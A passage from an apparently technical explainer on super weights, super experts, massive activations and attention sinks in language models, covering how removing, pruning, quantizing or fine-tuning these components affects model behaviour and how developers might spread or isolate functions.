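| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
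| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five more models, they zeroed the two largest weights instead, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But size is a poor way to find super weights. Yu and colleagues looked for a layer with both a neuron with extreme activity and an extreme output, then took the weight that connects the two. When Su and colleagues used that method on Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five models, they found four super weights, and removing them turned the model's answers into gibberish.

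Some mixture-of-experts models may have no super weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested four and found that zeroing the candidate weights stopped only the Qwen3 model from writing coherently. That model's three candidate weights were in the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified, one in each.

### From an extreme value to an attention sink

Super experts and super weights both produce massive activations, which are values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal in a few channels. A channel is one of the numbers in the running total that passes between layers. Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks. Each attention head divides a total weight of one among the tokens it can see. When none of those tokens is useful to a head, it often puts most of the weight on the first token, which is then called a sink.

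Qwen3 has one super expert in each of layers 1, 2 and 3, and the router gives the first token very high scores for all three. Each expert adds to the massive activations, which later layers carry forward. Heads in those layers then put much of their attention on the first token. When Su and colleagues removed the three experts, the massive activations disappeared and attention to the first token fell by about 90%.

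Load balancing doesn't prevent this. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink tokens still get high scores for super experts in models trained with balancing losses. This is unsurprising, because a balancing loss depends on total traffic. In a text of 2,048 tokens, an equal share for each of Qwen3's 128 experts per layer is 128 tokens. An expert could process the first token of every text and still have an ordinary load. Super experts differ in this way from the standing committee, whose members stand out by their share of the routing.

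In dense models, the extreme values appear abruptly in one or two early layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a single layer. But losing these values explains only part of the damage from removing Llama-7B's super weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the extreme activation, accuracy recovered to only 50.1%, regaining about 43% of what it had lost. The weight also affects every other token, and without it the model became much more likely to predict commas and words such as "the".

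### Whether feedback causes the concentration

Massive activations don't exist at the start of training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found that they often peak early in training and then decline. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed individual channels through the training of dense models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

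Some of the results look like a race with an early winner. Three training runs of Pythia-410M, which differed only in their random seed, had no top-three channels in common. In the most closely tracked run, the eventual winners were ahead by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and stayed ahead. Their share of the first token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

However, the early growth doesn't show an advantage that compounds. McClendon and colleagues estimate that the push on the largest channel falls in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is its size. If two channels both followed this rule, the difference between their squared sizes would stay constant. Two channels that started at sizes 2 and 1 would keep a difference of 3, so when the larger reached 10, the smaller would be at √97, or about 9.8. The channels would end up nearly equal, whereas the winner-take-all pathway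 race required growth faster than proportional to size.

The rule comes from the peak size of a single channel under different amounts of weight decay, so it may not hold for competing channels. It also doesn't cover the later stage, when the smaller channels erode. Adam's rescaling helps large channels resist weight decay at that stage, but the researchers found similar forces on channels that survived and channels that collapsed, and they don't know what determines which channels survive.

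There is even less evidence for super experts. Su and colleagues found the same three super experts in four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, including the base model, so these experts took on the role before post-training. They left how super experts form to future work. An experimenter could save a mixture-of-experts model early in training, make a different expert the leader on first tokens, and continue training. If the new leader kept the role, that would show an early lead matters. Measuring how each competing expert's growth depends on its size would then show whether the lead compounds.

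Another possibility is that every network needs some computation that these components happen to provide. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by training dense 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. The sink measure in the table shows how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink measure |
|---|---|---|---|
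| Ordinary | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46% |
| Each block's output also rescaled | 9.8 | 520 | 45% |
| Same, with queries and keys rescaled instead of the attention input | 10.0 | 92 | 42% |
| Bounded function instead of rescaling | 10.0 | 153 | 61% |
| Ordinary, without weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 34% |

The middle three designs have much smaller activations but predict text at least as well, so a network doesn't need massive activations to work well or even to form attention sinks. In another design, each head had a gate that could reduce the head's output depending on the current token. The gates removed nearly all massive activations and attention sinks, with little effect on perplexity. Heads probably need a way to contribute nothing, and an attention sink is one such way.

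The network's design creates the need for a function, and chance seems to determine which channels perform it. It is not yet known whether feedback then concentrates the work in so few of them.

### Easy to find, easy to break

A critical component is easy to find and monitor. Subramanian and colleagues found that nine weight positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples they tried. But testing only one prompt can be misleading, because Wesel found spikes that appeared with one demonstration prompt but vanished in the average over 100 varied prompts.

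A critical component is also easy to break by accident. Companies often prune a model to make it smaller, and the obvious method is to delete the experts that the router uses least. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) found that models pruned this way did poorly on most tests and often collapsed when few experts remained. The router may rarely use an expert that matters mainly for the first token, so this method could delete it.

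Quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory, creates a different problem. In the simple version that Yu and colleagues describe, the gap between neighbouring allowed values is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max-\min}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

where *N* is the number of bits. With 8 bits and values between −1 and 1, the gap is 2/127, or about 0.016. If one value is 1,000, the gap becomes about 7.9, and all the ordinary values round to the same number. Cutting the large value down to size would restore precision but might remove something the model depends on. Yu and colleagues instead store the few critical values separately at high precision, which they report makes simple rounding competitive with more elaborate methods.

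Ordinary fine-tuning seems less dangerous. In the models that Yu and colleagues checked, super weights were in the same positions after instruction training. But training only a model's largest or most critical weights can greatly reduce its accuracy. When Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to about 25%. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. They describe how they selected the weights inconsistently. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so most of the selected weights must not have been super weights.

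Removing a critical component reveals little about any particular capability. Without its super experts, Qwen3's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 89.6% to 42.4%, a larger drop than on any other standard test. But that test requires written solutions, which suffer most when a model starts repeating itself, so the drop doesn't establish that those experts store mathematics.

Even the broken model's behaviour is hard to interpret. Su and colleagues suggest that super experts help a model recognize when to stop, because the model kept writing after these experts were removed. But when Wesel removed only the critical weights from the same experts, the model often stopped immediately at ordinary settings.

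*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a more informative test, replacing each massive activation with a fixed value such as its average. If perplexity stays about the same, the activation acted as a constant and carried little information about the particular text. If setting it to zero causes damage but replacing it with the fixed value does not, the model needs the constant, and deleting the component that produces it would be a poor way to remove knowledge of a subject.

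Removal may not last either. McClendon and colleagues suppressed a massive activation in a 51-million-parameter model by zeroing the weights that produced it, but the activation began to return when they trained the model further.

### Spreading a function and the cost to separability

The extra rescaling and the gates in Sun and colleagues' experiments are possible defences against concentration, because they reduce the need for a few extreme values. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Qwen3-Next uses gated attention partly for this reason. Changing the optimizer may help too. McClendon and colleagues cite a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers replaced Adam and trained it on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers appearing. Smaller activations don't guarantee lower concentration, though, so developers should still compare the damage from removing the most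 important components with the damage from removing random ones.

Even a concentrated function can have some redundancy. In Pythia-410M at step 16,000, removing any one of the three leading channels lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Removing only one channel therefore underestimates how much the model depends on the group.

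Spreading a function across many experts prevents a single failure from destroying it, but also makes it harder to remove on purpose. Suppose one of a network's ten experts fails at random. If a capability depends entirely on one expert, there is a 10% chance of losing all of it. If all ten contribute equally, the network loses a tenth of the capability whichever expert fails. The average loss is the same in both cases. But to delete the capability when it is spread evenly, a developer would have to remove all ten experts, along with everything else they do.

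Wesel suggests that this trade-off could explain why only the Qwen3 model broke. Its developers balanced expert use over very large batches of text, which lets each expert specialize more. This may have left fewer copies of important functions elsewhere. Wesel calls this a hypothesis and didn't test it, because that would require expensive training runs.

A developer can spread some functions across many components and isolate others. General machinery, such as an attention head's ability to contribute nothing, is a good candidate for spreading because nobody wants to remove it. So is refusing dangerous requests, which should survive pruning and fine-tuning. Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses is a better candidate for isolation in a removable module. Removing that knowledge without damaging the other functions is difficult when they share components, so the developer should measure how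 concentrated those functions are and how separable the knowledge is, both on the same finished model.
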